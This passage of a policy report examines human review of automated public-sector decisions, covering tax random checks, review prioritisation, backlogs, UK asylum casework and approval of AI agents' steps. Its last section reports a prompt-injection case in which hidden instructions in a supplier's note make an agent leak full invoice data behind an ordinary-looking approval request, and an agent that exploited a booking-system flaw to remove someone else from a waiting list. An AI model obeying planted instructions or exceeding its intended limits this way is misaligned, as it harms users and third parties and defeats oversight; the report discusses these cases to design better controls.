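About 66 of every 1,000 entries go wrong, but this overall figure doesn't show how many of those errors are in the automatic band, which nobody checks. There would be 24 if that band were 97% accurate and 40 if it were 95% accurate. One-click approval is also a weak check, because the official sees a suggested answer and has little reason to open the document. That may be acceptable for most misrouted letters, but it is less acceptable for an appeal with a deadline, and a confidence band isn't based on the consequences of sending a letter to the wrong department.

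### Random selection in German tax offices

German tax law requires checks for confident errors. Under section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, tax authorities may use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need a closer look only if officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, review the cases the system picks out, though not necessarily in full, and can choose other cases for a full examination. The authorities must also check regularly whether the system is meeting its aims.

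The law does not define "sufficient". The state of Rhineland-Palatinate set the share of income tax returns selected at random at 3%. From the 2018 tax year, it lowered the share to 2%, the level in the other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2% is about 26,000.

In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state's audit court, examined how four tax offices handled income tax returns. Normally the software either issues an assessment without any official reading the return or flags specific points for an official to check. Officials generally check only those points, but they are supposed to examine everything in a randomly selected case.

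The auditors found that officials had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than the others. Of 488 such assessments, 293, or 60%, had defects. Officials had made further enquiries in only one case in five. They had not even done simple checks, such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace, when the figures looked doubtful. The tax in these cases was more than 175,000 euros too low on balance. (The 60% is not the software's error rate. It includes cases in which an official failed to look into something that may have been correct.)

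This undermined the purpose of the random selection. The working groups that adjust the software's rules for the whole country relied mostly on random cases. If an official overlooks an error that the software also overlooked, the case counts as evidence that the software works. The auditors asked for clear instructions that officials should request the necessary documents, not dismiss any amount as too small, and not accept a claim merely because it seems plausible. The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before their training and were already changing more assessments.

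Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reported similar problems. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's audit court (ORH), the state's finance ministry rejected special quality teams for random cases because other states had no evidence that such teams helped. The auditors answered that only one other state had them. In November 2024 the ministry reported that it had covered the subject in training and at a conference for managers, and the auditors considered their concerns largely met. Training is a reasonable start, but only a new check of finished cases would show whether officials now examine cases more closely.

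The invented agency could check a random sample of unreferred decisions without more staff. Suppose it stops referring the 100 least important of its 800 cases and uses the 20 hours this saves to examine 50 random unreferred decisions a week, at 24 minutes each. If 12 of the 650 decisions examined over 13 weeks are wrong, the estimated error rate among unreferred decisions is about 1.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 3.2%. That interval corresponds to between about 35 and 106 wrong decisions a week.

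The extra minutes matter because in an ordinary review with a 60% catch rate, caseworkers would probably notice only seven of those 12 errors, and the agency would think its unreviewed decisions were safer than they are. When the agency finds an error the system made with high confidence, it should look for others with the same cause, since correcting one case out of thousands achieves little.

### Ranking cases by the harm a review can prevent

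Confidence and severity each leave out something the other includes, so it makes sense to combine them. A useful ranking rule also takes into account how likely reviewers are to notice the error and how long they need:

priority = chance of error × harm × catch rate ÷ minutes of review

The result is the harm a minute of review is expected to prevent. The table applies the rule to two outputs, with harm on a scale where a misfiled document counts as 1.

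| | Stopped benefit | Misfiled document |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 30% |
| Harm if wrong | 50 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Minutes of review | 10 | 5 |
| Priority | 0.06 | 0.036 |

Stopped benefits come first for review, even though the software is right in 98% of these cases, because an hour spent on them prevents 3.6 units of harm on average, compared with about 2.2 for an hour spent on documents. A confidence threshold would have reversed this order. The same reasoning can help decide which actions of an AI agent (software that plans and carries out a series of steps) need an official's approval.

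The rule does not account for false corrections. A caseworker who wrongly cancels a justified stop also causes harm, because the claimant may later have to repay the money. If that harm counts as 5 and the false correction rate is 3%, the priority of the stopped benefit falls from 0.06 to about 0.045. The priority of the document falls to 0.032, so the order stays the same. The order would change only if wrongly continuing a payment counted as about 10 or more.

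An agency should estimate the chance of error from random checks of each type of decision, because a raw confidence score may mean very little. It should also measure the catch rate separately for each type. If caseworkers can't open the records that would reveal a mistake, their catch rate for stopped benefits might be 5%. The priority then drops to 0.005, far below that of the document. Stopped benefits still matter, so the agency should get its caseworkers the records, or repair the software, before it spends hundreds of hours on reviews that would rarely find an error.

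The rule is only as reliable as these estimates, however precise its scores look. An agency could therefore reasonably sort its decisions into five or six groups and rank those, instead of calculating a score for every case. It might also decide that some actions, such as ending a person's only income, need a review whatever their score.

### Who sets the harm weights

In the example, the stopped benefit comes first only if its harm weight is above 30. At 25, its priority would be 0.03 and the documents would come before it. Someone has to decide whether a wrongly stopped benefit is 25 or 50 times as bad as a misfiled letter. Data cannot settle this, because it is a judgement about what the public service owes people.

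In many projects, the supplier or a technical team will make this judgement without noticing when it chooses a threshold. Yorke also examined 37 documents on AI in public services from UK and EU bodies. They call for organisations to test their systems and have people review outputs where the stakes are high, but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. One British testing framework gives the example of a standard under which reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That may be fine for meeting summaries, but it would be far too low for decisions to stop benefits.

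Agencies know their own work, which is a good reason to leave them some discretion. Yorke accepts this but argues that they should have to justify their choices. The paper proposes that each system have a short record that includes the review rule, the person responsible for the assessment and the events that should trigger further action. Yorke has not tested whether such a record would help.

For harm weights, the people who see the consequences should supply the evidence. Debt advisers and claimants' groups know what happens to a household that loses a month's income, and caseworkers know which mistakes are hard to undo. A named senior official should then approve the weights and answer for them. The finance department should not set them alone, because an agency under pressure to save money could give overpayments a high weight and send its reviewers after those. (It could also lower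 the weights when reviewers are busy, which raises problems of its own.)

It is harder to decide whether to publish the weights. German law forbids publishing the details of tax risk systems if this could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. This is a legitimate concern, since people who know that nobody checks claims below a certain amount can stay below it. But it applies much more to rules for detecting fraud than to an agency's view of how harmful it is to stop a benefit wrongly. The agency could publish its harm weights and keep its fraud rules confidential.

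Before adopting the weights, the agency should double and halve each one and see which cases move in or out of review. Nobody needs to argue about a weight's exact value if hardly any cases move, but if hundreds do, the public has good reason to want to know who chose it.

### Learning to defer

The ranking rule requires people to estimate where review helps most. In "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning, a model learns this from data. For each case it either produces an answer or passes the case to a human expert. The usual method starts from past cases for which researchers know the right answer, the model's answer and the expert's. They then train a rule for passing cases on, with the aim of minimising

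total errors = the model's errors on cases it keeps + the expert's errors on cases it passes on

A learned rule therefore depends on how accurate caseworkers are as well as how uncertain the software is. If the software is right in 80% of cases with irregular wages and caseworkers are right in 92%, referring 100 of these cases to caseworkers avoids 12 errors. If the software is right in 60% of its predictions about whether claimants will find work within a year and caseworkers are right in 55%, referring 100 of these adds five errors. A confidence threshold would refer the predictions first, because the software is less certain about them, but a learned rule would refer the wage cases.

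Most of this research assumes one model and one human who always has time, and it usually trains the rule once, on old data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) drops these assumptions. Its method learns during use how well each person or model handles different kinds of cases, and it limits how many cases each can take over the long run. These limits can represent workload, staffing or availability. A benefits office could use a similar method to send self-employment cases to the caseworkers who handle them best without overloading them.

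*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model whose way of answering is fixed and experts who have limited capacity. In this setting, referring a case to a free reviewer takes little more than her time, but if she already has a long queue, it also delays other cases, so the benefit of the review has to be larger to justify it.

Letting the length of the queue determine which cases a person checks makes sense for efficiency, but it is uncomfortable in public administration. Two claimants with identical files could get different treatment because one applied on a quiet Tuesday and the other after a public holiday. An agency that uses such a rule would need to exempt its most serious decisions, so that their review never depends on the queue.

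*To Defer or Not to Defer?* also points out that the system learns from human answers that arrive late, and only for the cases it referred. If a benefits system never refers stopped payments, it gets no evidence that some of them are wrong, so it cannot learn to refer them. Learning therefore makes random checks more important, because without them a mistaken rule can block the evidence that would correct it.

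The invented agency would find it difficult to train such a rule, because it would need many cases that its own caseworkers had decided and whose right answers were known. If it used their past decisions as the right answers, the model would learn to treat their shared mistakes as correct. Seeded cases would give too few results per caseworker to show who is good at what. The research also often assumes that the expert decides in place of the model, but a caseworker reviewing a case normally sees the software's answer and may lean towards it. For a small agency, ranking cases by type of decision is a better start and much easier to explain to a claimant who asks why nobody looked at her case.

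### Unusual households and the slow lane

A referral rule also affects who waits. Do Nascimento objects that people may wait longer if they have variable incomes, mixed documents or non-standard addresses, or write in a less familiar variety of a language. Referral may spare them a wrong answer from the software, but they get no answer until an official is free. Many of them already find government the hardest to deal with. The average waiting time can fall even if the software makes 80% of cases faster and the other 20% slower.

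He offers no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. The German tax software flags facts that a taxpayer declares for the first time and figures that differ greatly from last year's. People who have just separated, moved or started a business are therefore more likely to need an official than people whose lives stay the same. Canada's immigration tool similarly put Haitian applicants on a slower track.

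Suppose that 400 of the invented agency's 4,000 weekly decisions concern households with irregular incomes, and that it refers 240 of these for review, along with 560 of the other 3,600. If a review takes ten working days and other decisions take effect at once, households with irregular incomes wait six working days on average, and everyone else waits about one and a half. The caseworkers treat every file in the queue alike, so the whole difference comes from the referral rule.

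This can reasonably be defended because the software probably makes more mistakes about these households, so they benefit most from a review. They may also wait no longer than they did when officials handled every case. If the agency cut their referrals from 240 to 80 a week to make waiting times more equal, and the software got 15% of the dropped cases wrong, 24 more wrong decisions a week would escape review. Referring more of the easy cases would also make waiting times more equal, but only by making everyone wait longer.

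The defence fails if the agency uses the time it saves on easy cases to cut staff, because fewer people are then left to handle the difficult ones. It also doesn't justify making someone go without money in the meantime. Do Nascimento's main remedy is a safe hold, so that nobody loses a benefit or misses a deadline because the software's result was uncertain. He would allow exceptions for urgent matters of public safety. New claimants have no payment to protect, so they need something else, such as a provisional payment with a clear explanation of when they might have to repay it.

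The ranking rule can make the slow lane worse, because it divides by the minutes a review takes. A decision to stop a benefit for a household with three employers might have a 10% chance of being wrong but take an hour to review. Its priority is 0.05, lower than the 0.06 of a simple case that is one-fifth as likely to be wrong. Spending that hour on other cases would prevent more harm, but applying the rule strictly would deny people a check because their lives are complicated. An agency can prevent this by reserving some review hours for long cases and ranking those cases only against each other.

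The agency can also reduce the number of unusual cases that need a review. If one kind of household is often referred, the form may lack a suitable answer, or the software may lack a rule for a common situation. Once a caseworker has confirmed that a claimant's income varies with the seasons, the system should record this and not refer her every month for the same reason. If this halved the referrals of households with irregular incomes, caseworkers would save 24 hours a week, which they could spend on the households that still have to wait.

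Do Nascimento describes how the New Zealand Police used central case management and automated routing to clear a backlog of 5,000 non-emergency reports. Response times fell from as much as two weeks to four hours. These were not reviews of automated decisions, and faster answers are not always better, but the example suggests that delays in human review depend partly on how the work is organised.

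People whose cases are waiting for an official also need a way to tell the agency that something has gone wrong. According to do Nascimento, the OECD found in 2026 that 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed used AI somewhere in government, but only eight had feedback or complaint mechanisms for it. It would cost very little to send claimants a letter saying that their case is waiting for an official, how long this usually takes and whom to call if they are running out of money. The agency would also learn from the calls which cases it had wrongly assumed could wait.

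## Keeping a backlog under control

Other duties took a quarter of the hypothetical agency's review time for eight weeks, and it now has 1,400 open cases, 1,000 more than usual. Its caseworkers have their six hours a week back, but the extra cases will take longer to clear than they took to build up.

### Why recovery takes so long

Caseworkers complete 900 reviews a week while 800 new cases arrive, so only the remaining 100 reviews reduce the queue:

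weeks to recover = extra open cases ÷ (reviews a week − arrivals a week)

For the invented agency, that is 1,000 ÷ 100, or ten weeks. The queue grew for eight weeks, with an average of 500 extra cases open, which adds up to 4,000 weeks of extra waiting. The ten-week recovery adds another 5,000, so more than half of the extra waiting happens after managers have fixed the shortage.

If arrivals rise by only 5%, to 840 a week, clearing the backlog takes nearly 17 weeks, and if they rise to 900, the backlog never clears. An agency with just enough staff for its average workload cannot clear the backlog left by a bad month.

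Managers can clear a backlog faster by shortening reviews. If each review took ten minutes instead of twelve, caseworkers would complete 1,080 a week and clear the extra cases in less than four weeks. But if they saved those two minutes by not telephoning anyone, the share of errors they catch would fall to about 51%, and they would miss about 60 more errors in that time.

### What each lever does

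The table shows how quickly other measures would clear the 1,000 extra cases.

| Measure | Arrivals a week | Reviews a week | Weeks to clear (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hours, no other change | 800 | 900 | 10 |
| All six hours protected from interruptions | 800 | 970 | 6 |
| 100 fewer referrals | 700 | 900 | 5 |
| Better case files (10.5 minutes a review) | 800 | 1,030 | 4 |
| Two hours' overtime for each caseworker | 800 | 1,200 | 2.5 |
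| Pause on half the referrals | 400 | 900 | 2 |

The safety the agency loses by referring fewer cases depends on which cases it drops. If the 100 cases dropped each week are typical, about 17 or 18 of them are wrong. Caseworkers would have corrected 10 or 11 of those and introduced two or three new errors, so about eight more wrong decisions go through each week. But if the agency drops 100 cases of a type in which only 5% of decisions are wrong, it loses almost no safety, because caseworkers would have corrected three errors and introduced almost three. The agency can make this choice quickly only if it already knows the error rate for each type of decision. It should also leave its harm weights alone, since a wrongly stopped benefit does as much harm in a busy week as in a quiet one. It is more honest to raise the score a case needs for review, and to set a date for lowering it again, than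 to change the weights.

Overtime works quickly because experienced staff do it, though tired reviewers may miss more. Hiring is much slower because new staff need time to learn. The UK's Home Office offers some evidence, although its asylum caseworkers decide claims themselves instead of reviewing software. Managers felt that new caseworkers took seven months on average to become fully effective, according to *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. People who left the job had typically stayed about 11 months, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), so they would have been fully effective for only about four months.

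New reviewers also take up their colleagues' time, so hiring them suits a permanent shortfall rather than a temporary queue. If the invented agency hired six people and each needed an hour a week from an experienced caseworker, it would complete 30 fewer reviews a week at first, and recovery would take 14 weeks instead of ten.

Protected hours carry little risk for the people whose cases are under review, but claimants who need an interview or a phone call may wait longer.

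Better forms and case files are the only measure likely to reduce both waiting and errors. If a form asks for payslips at the start, caseworkers might make half as many calls, which would save a minute per case. A screen that lists the months and employers the software counted might save another half minute. In the asylum system, the National Audit Office found that staff received files missing evidence from earlier stages and had to ask for documents or hold a second interview. But a new form can take months to introduce, so it usually helps with the next queue. The gains may also be modest. In Home Office trials of fuller screening and questionnaires, officials could have decided only about 3% of claims without an interview.

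Priority rules change who waits, but they don't increase the number of reviews. Since July 2024 the Home Office has prioritised people who receive accommodation or other support, because hotels are expensive. This makes sense for the budget, but someone with a strong claim who is staying with a cousin may wait longer because she costs the state less. The invented agency could put the most serious cases first and still reserve a fifth of its review hours for the oldest ones, whatever their score.

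Officials can safely decide cases in batches only when the decision favours the people affected. Suppose a software update counts one employer's wages twice, and the system proposes to stop 300 benefits as a result. An official who has confirmed the cause can cancel all 300 stops together and save 60 hours of review. Approving all 300 together would not be a review, because nobody would have examined any of them. Even favourable batch decisions need a record of the reasons. Inspectors found that the Home Office had put 11 of 102 asylum cases through a streamlined process, although it had told them it was not using one, and that many of the files had no minutes explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that its case system held the reasons elsewhere, and that it had since ended the practice.

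Pausing the software shortens the queue faster than any other measure in the table, but it postpones much of the work. Suppose half of all referrals are proposals to stop a benefit, and the agency halts these for two weeks. The queue returns to normal, but 800 postponed proposals remain. With capacity for 100 extra reviews a week, caseworkers need another eight weeks to review them, so the full recovery still takes ten weeks. The pause is still worthwhile if technicians use it to fix a faulty rule, and it spares people the worry of a pending decision.

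Pausing decisions while cases keep arriving is a mistake. After the Illegal Migration Act 2023, the Home Office in effect stopped deciding the claims of people who had arrived illegally since March that year. When it resumed in July 2024, it had an additional backlog, according to the National Audit Office.

### A threshold that triggers action

Managers often wait too long to use any of these measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that decision in advance. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report for the federal industry department, but the report does not commit the government. It covers systems of many AI agents, though the proposal would suit any review queue.

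An organisation first sets the maximum load a reviewer can sustain over a given period for each level of risk. If the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The organisation also tracks the age of queued items, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, escalations, overrides and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

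The invented agency's limit would normally be 30 reviews per caseworker a week. When other duties cut their review time to 4.5 hours, the limit falls to 22 or 23, but 27 cases per caseworker still arrive. Arrivals exceed the limit in the first week, but no case is late until the tenth. If the software then held back its 125 least urgent proposals each week, such as checks for small overpayments, the queue would not grow. The agency would still have 1,000 checks to do later or drop, but fewer people would be waiting for an answer.

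Reid and colleagues leave the workload limit to each organisation. *Flow-by-Flow* describes how to find it by plotting reviewers' workload against their error rate for each type of task, then setting the limit safely below the point where errors start to rise. A benefits office would need months of records to do this, and would need to count errors discovered only later.

Of the three permitted responses, the pause is the most useful. Slowing the system down only moves the wait elsewhere unless people are protected in the meantime, and new reviewers rarely arrive in time. Managers will resist a pause because everyone can see it, so it should start automatically, and a named senior official should have to justify ending it early.

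### Approve, refuse or hold

Even a well-run agency will sometimes miss its time limit, and it needs a rule for what happens then. It can approve, which here means deciding in favour of the person the action affects. It can refuse, which means deciding against that person. Or it can hold, so that nothing changes until an official has decided. (Some agencies might simply let the software's result take effect. If the software proposed something harmful, this amounts to a refusal.)

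| Case | Approve | Refuse | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed stop to a benefit | Some people keep money they are not entitled to | A household may lose its income without a check | Payments continue for now |
| Visa application | Someone may enter without a check | The applicant loses because the agency was late | The applicant may miss a course or a job |
| Fraud penalty | Some real fraud goes unpunished | Someone innocent may have to pay | Nobody pays yet, but the accusation remains |
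| Urgent child-protection alert | The alert closes and a child may be in danger | The family faces drastic measures without a check | A child may stay in danger |

For an existing benefit, a hold is the best default. Approval would also protect the household, but the agency would drop every case it failed to review in time. For a new claim, the agency should pair the hold with a provisional payment, because there is no existing payment to continue.

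The choice is harder for a visa. Approval by default could let in someone whose application raised a security concern, and removing a person is much harder than refusing a visa. Refusal by default punishes the applicant for the agency's delay. A hold is the least bad option, as long as people with a fixed date, such as the start of a university term, can get a faster review. If the applicant already lives in the country, the hold must also extend her permission to stay, or she could lose her legal status while she waits.

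A fraud penalty should first be put on hold, then lapse if it is still unreviewed at a second deadline, perhaps six months later. A person should not live under an accusation indefinitely because an office is short of staff. The agency can still reclaim an overpayment separately, so it gives up only the penalty. Some guilty people will escape punishment, which is a good reason to review the largest cases first.

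An urgent child-protection alert should have a time limit measured in hours. If no one has reviewed it by then, it should go straight to a duty social worker who checks on the child, because none of the three defaults is acceptable in this case. The public-safety exception that do Nascimento allows should cover only this check. Taking a child from her family is itself a high-risk step, so a missed deadline should not trigger it.

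### What a safe hold costs

Do Nascimento argues for a safe hold on the grounds that an institution should bear the cost of its own uncertainty. That cost can be high. Suppose 400 of the invented agency's weekly referrals are proposals to stop a benefit of 200 euros a week, and 70 of them are wrong. If review takes two weeks, a safe hold means paying 132,000 euros to the 330 households no longer entitled to the money. Without the hold, the other 70 households would wrongly go without 28,000 euros in total while they wait.

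In purely financial terms, the hold seems to cost more than it saves. It is worthwhile if losing a euro hurts a poor household at least 4.7 times as much as spending a euro unnecessarily hurts the public. That seems likely when the benefit pays the rent, and the required ratio is lower if the agency recovers some of the money. If only 2% of the proposals were wrong, however, the ratio would be 49 to one. The main argument for a hold would then be fairness, because an agency that thinks a decision needs checking should not enforce it before the check.

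Recovering the money creates another problem, because the households may have spent it in good faith. The agency could agree to reclaim only what it paid before its own review deadline, so that late reviews do not increase claimants' debts.

A safe hold also gives the agency a financial reason to review proposed stops quickly, because slow reviews no longer save it money. Each extra week of waiting instead adds 66,000 euros to the cost of a week's referrals, while 60 hours of overtime at 40 euros an hour would cost 2,400 euros.

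The UK asylum system shows where this pressure can lead. While asylum seekers wait for a decision, the state supports those who would otherwise be destitute, which works somewhat like a safe hold. In 2024-25 the Home Office spent about £3.4 billion on accommodation and support, and £442 million on intake and casework. Although these costs were a strong reason to make careful and prompt decisions, the response was often a short-term effort to fix one part of the system, according to the National Audit Office. In November 2025 the government proposed to replace its duty to support destitute asylum seekers with a power to do so under certain conditions. A hold that exists only as office policy could disappear just as easily when the queue grows, so it is safer to put the hold in law.

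### Compound growth and a price on review

All these measures assume that the agency can eventually catch up. Naito, who wrote *Flow-by-Flow*, doubts this where generative AI lets people submit more and longer material. Hiring usually adds a similar number of reviewers each year, whereas the load can grow by a percentage of an ever larger total:

load after t years = present load × (1 + g)^t

capacity after t years = present capacity × (1 + a × t)

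If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large that amount is. When the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity and then holding it constant gains only 2.6 years. Naito concludes that institutions should slow the growth of the load.

The invented agency already uses 89% of its review capacity. If its workload grew 30% a year and it hired no one, it would run out of capacity in about five months. Doubling the staff would extend this to about three years, but halving the growth rate would extend it to only ten months. An office with little spare capacity therefore needs more reviewers first, and slower growth matters more once it has some slack.

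A benefits agency's load also seems unlikely to compound for long. Naito limits his argument to institutions where anyone can submit and output can grow faster than review, such as patent offices and journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The number of people who can claim a benefit is more limited, and the agency decides how many cases its software refers for review. Complaints and supporting letters could still grow longer if claimants write them with AI. Naito has no direct evidence on how fast the work per case is growing.

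Naito proposes capping reviewers' total hours and requiring people to give up some of their own time when they make unusually demanding submissions. Software counts features such as pages and references, without judging the content. It divides each count by the typical number, then multiplies together the ratios above one. If the result exceeds a threshold, the submission enters the queue only after the submitter has given up the required time. In Naito's illustration, she waits at an office that checks her identity at the start and end. He chooses time rather than money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.

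The required wait would deter some of the people the review is meant to protect. A claimant with three employers might send 30 documents where ten are typical, and eight pages of explanation instead of the typical four. Her score would be 3 × 2, or 6. With a threshold of 2 and a base wait of two hours, she would have to sit in an office for six hours. If each hour costs her ten euros in lost wages or childcare, she would rationally give up a correction worth 40 euros, even if the agency owes it to her. An organised fraud ring with more at stake could pay people to wait.

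Naito acknowledges much of this. He would count a submission as legally filed on the day it arrives, provide urgent lanes, and let staff waive the wait because of disability, distance or income. In a benefits office, so many people would qualify that waiver decisions could create another queue. He does not recommend the waiting scheme as it stands, and thinks journals and private platforms are more realistic places to start. In his simulation, the full design delays overload by a median of three years, but its input ranges are assumptions. The advantage disappears in most runs if people learn to get around the score within about six years.

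The cap is more useful to a public agency than the price. It keeps reviews from becoming rushed, although the queue can still grow without limit. The agency could also charge its own departments for review, so that a team whose software refers 200 cases a week would pay for 40 hours of caseworkers' time. This would give teams a reason to improve their forms and data, but also a reason to refer too few cases, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the decisions they didn't refer.

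### The UK's asylum drive of 2023

In December 2022 the British government promised to clear its "legacy" asylum backlog, the claims made before June 2022, within a year. By 29 October 2023, 32,109 of the original 98,307 claims remained, according to evidence to MPs reported by EIN, an immigration law website. At the end of the year the government announced that it had cleared them, and credited 1,200 extra caseworkers and a tripling of productivity. The Home Office made more than four times as many initial decisions in 2023 as in 2022.

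This was a real help to people who had waited years for an answer, but the promise covered only older claims. At the end of 2023, 97,787 people or families were still waiting for an initial decision on newer or unfinished claims.

Some cases also left the backlog without a decision on their merits. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's Asylum Backlog* (2023) explains that the Home Office can treat a claim as withdrawn if the person misses an interview or returns a questionnaire late. IPPR's *Quick decisions on asylum ‘could come back to haunt’ the Home Office* (2024), using official statistics, reports over 8,000 withdrawals in the last quarter of 2023, about three-quarters of them of this kind. The Sunday Post reported that David Neal, then chief inspector, found that withdrawals made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022 and that only one had undergone formal quality assurance. While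 claimants had to meet deadlines, the Home Office still had no standard for its own waiting times nearly five years after inspectors asked it, in 2021, to publish one.

The Home Office checks a sample of its decisions and aims for 75% to be satisfactory. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calculated the results of these checks from Home Office data.

| Period | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
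|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

An unsatisfactory decision often means that the official did not explore an important fact or gave weak reasons, and usually not that the outcome was wrong. The figures are also uncertain, since the Home Office's analysis gives 62% for the last period and inspectors could not reconcile this with the other figure. But quality had clearly fallen since the period from July 2019 to December 2020, when the Home Office met its target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others.

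The inspectors attribute the decline to several causes. In 2023 the Home Office recruited over 800 decision-makers without testing them for the skills the job required. It also introduced a two-hour limit for interviews, which 77% of the decision-makers who answered a survey considered too short. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18% of interviews had to be followed by another, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection, when there was no limit. The Home Office points out that it has allowed longer interviews since November 2024. Even so, the follow-up interviews evidently took up much of the time saved by shortening the first ones.

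Appeals also rose, from about 8,000 in 2022-23 to more than 29,000 in 2023-24. By March 2025 the tribunal had 73,000 open asylum and human rights cases, almost five times as many as in 2019-20, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*. The Ministry of Justice later told a parliamentary committee that appeals were taking nearly 60 weeks, according to Beyond The Vote's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2026).

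The first rise in appeals may have been due to the greater number of initial decisions. These more than quadrupled while appeals nearly quadrupled, though over slightly different years, so appeals could have risen about as much even if quality had stayed constant. The National Audit Office, however, believes that poor decisions created extra work for the tribunals. The chief inspector did not examine this and says that it needs more research. The Home Office maintains in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it sped up processing while preserving the integrity of the system.

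Other evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In 2024, a Home Office unit re-examined a limited number of refusals before their appeals and withdrew some of them. In 74% of those withdrawals, the reason was that the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. Mistaken approvals also don't show up in appeals. In one small check in 2025, the Home Office found that 37 of 47 grants of asylum lacked enough evidence to support the decision.

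Reducing the backlog did not always lower the quality of decisions. From the end of 2023 to October 2025, the number of cases awaiting a decision fell by 40%, while the share of satisfactory decisions rose. Quality was still poor, but the improvement suggests that rushed recruitment and training caused the worst damage, which an agency can avoid.

### AI tools for the people in the queue

The Home Office has also tried to help its caseworkers with AI tools, including one that summarises case notes and one that searches policy documents. By July 2025 the search tool was available in every asylum office, but inspectors found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey that month, 95 had used the search tool and only six had used the summary tool. About 22% of all respondents agreed that AI tools had made them more productive,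 and 15% disagreed. Most of the rest had no view or had not used any. Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

None of this shows that AI reduced the backlog. The number of waiting cases was already falling, and hardly anyone used the tool most likely to save reading time.

For the invented agency, a good summary might cut reading from five minutes to two. Caseworkers could then complete 1,200 reviews a week and clear the extra cases in two and a half weeks. But they would be using one program's summary of the file to check another program's decision. If the summary leaves out the payslip that shows the double-counted wages, even an attentive caseworker will approve the stop. Before relying on such a tool, the agency should give caseworkers seeded cases in which the error is visible only in the original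 documents, and compare how many errors they catch with and without the summary.

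## Approving the actions of AI agents

A caseworker who reviews a proposal to stop a benefit has one result to examine. An AI agent works in steps and can produce many results in a single case. When a claimant reports a new job, an agent might read her message, look up the employer, request a payslip, change her income record, recalculate her benefit and send her a letter. An agency that wants a person to approve the agent's work has to choose which of these steps to show the reviewer, and when.

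### What changes when software takes many steps

An agent that needs approval for each step can send an official a dozen small requests for a case that used to need one review. Each request may look harmless even if the steps together do harm. Suppose an agent may deduct up to 50 euros at a time from a benefit, and it recovers an overpayment through five deductions of 40 euros in one month. An official who sees each deduction separately has no reason to object, but the household loses 200 euros that month.

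Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a cumulative authorization failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the report. The agent then requests approval to send the file. The request looks ordinary and names the right auditor, but it doesn't show that the file contains the full rows.

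An agent may also do more than anyone intended. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A benefits agent asked to find one claimant an early interview might similarly cancel another claimant's. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents can exceed the user's intentions even while staying within their permissions.

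Many of an agent's actions cannot be undone. If an agent writes to the wrong employer, a caseworker can correct the record the next day, but the employer will already know that the claimant receives benefits.

### Where to put the approval

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a reviewer approves every action. At the second, the reviewer approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the reviewer approves only critical steps or intervenes when something fails. At the loosest level, the reviewer only observes, and the organisation may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

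Suppose the invented agency gives an agent 500 cases a week, in addition to the agency's ordinary reviews. Its caseworkers have 20 hours left after those reviews.

| What officials examine | Requests a week | Time for each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 12 in each case | 6,000 | 30 seconds | 50 |
| The plan and the final result | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 |
| Only actions that could do serious or lasting harm | 80 | 12 minutes | 16 |
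| A random sample of the other cases, afterwards | 20 | 12 minutes | 4 |

Approving every action takes as long as approving two things per case, but it gives the caseworker 30 seconds for each approval instead of three minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to check that a letter has the right address. With three minutes, she can compare the agent's plan with the claimant's message and notice that the plan involves an employer the claimant left last year. Either arrangement would take 30 more hours than the agency has.

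Asking for approval more often also causes more needless interruptions. If caseworkers wrongly reject 3% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, a case with 12 harmless requests has about a 31% chance of at least one rejection.

Approving a plan lets an official see the steps together before any of them takes effect. She can also improve the plan, which IMDA considers more productive in complex cases than a simple yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes plan review, changes to proposed actions and mid-task redirection among the alternatives to approving or rejecting. But an agent usually makes its plan before it has read all the documents, so the system has to request approval again if the agent departs from the plan. Someone should still examine any result that could do serious harm.

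If officials approve only irreversible actions, the agency has to decide what counts as irreversible. An action should count if the agency can't undo the harm to the person, even if it can restore the database. The rule also needs to cover totals, such as all deductions in a month, because an agent could otherwise cause a serious loss through small steps that no official reviews.

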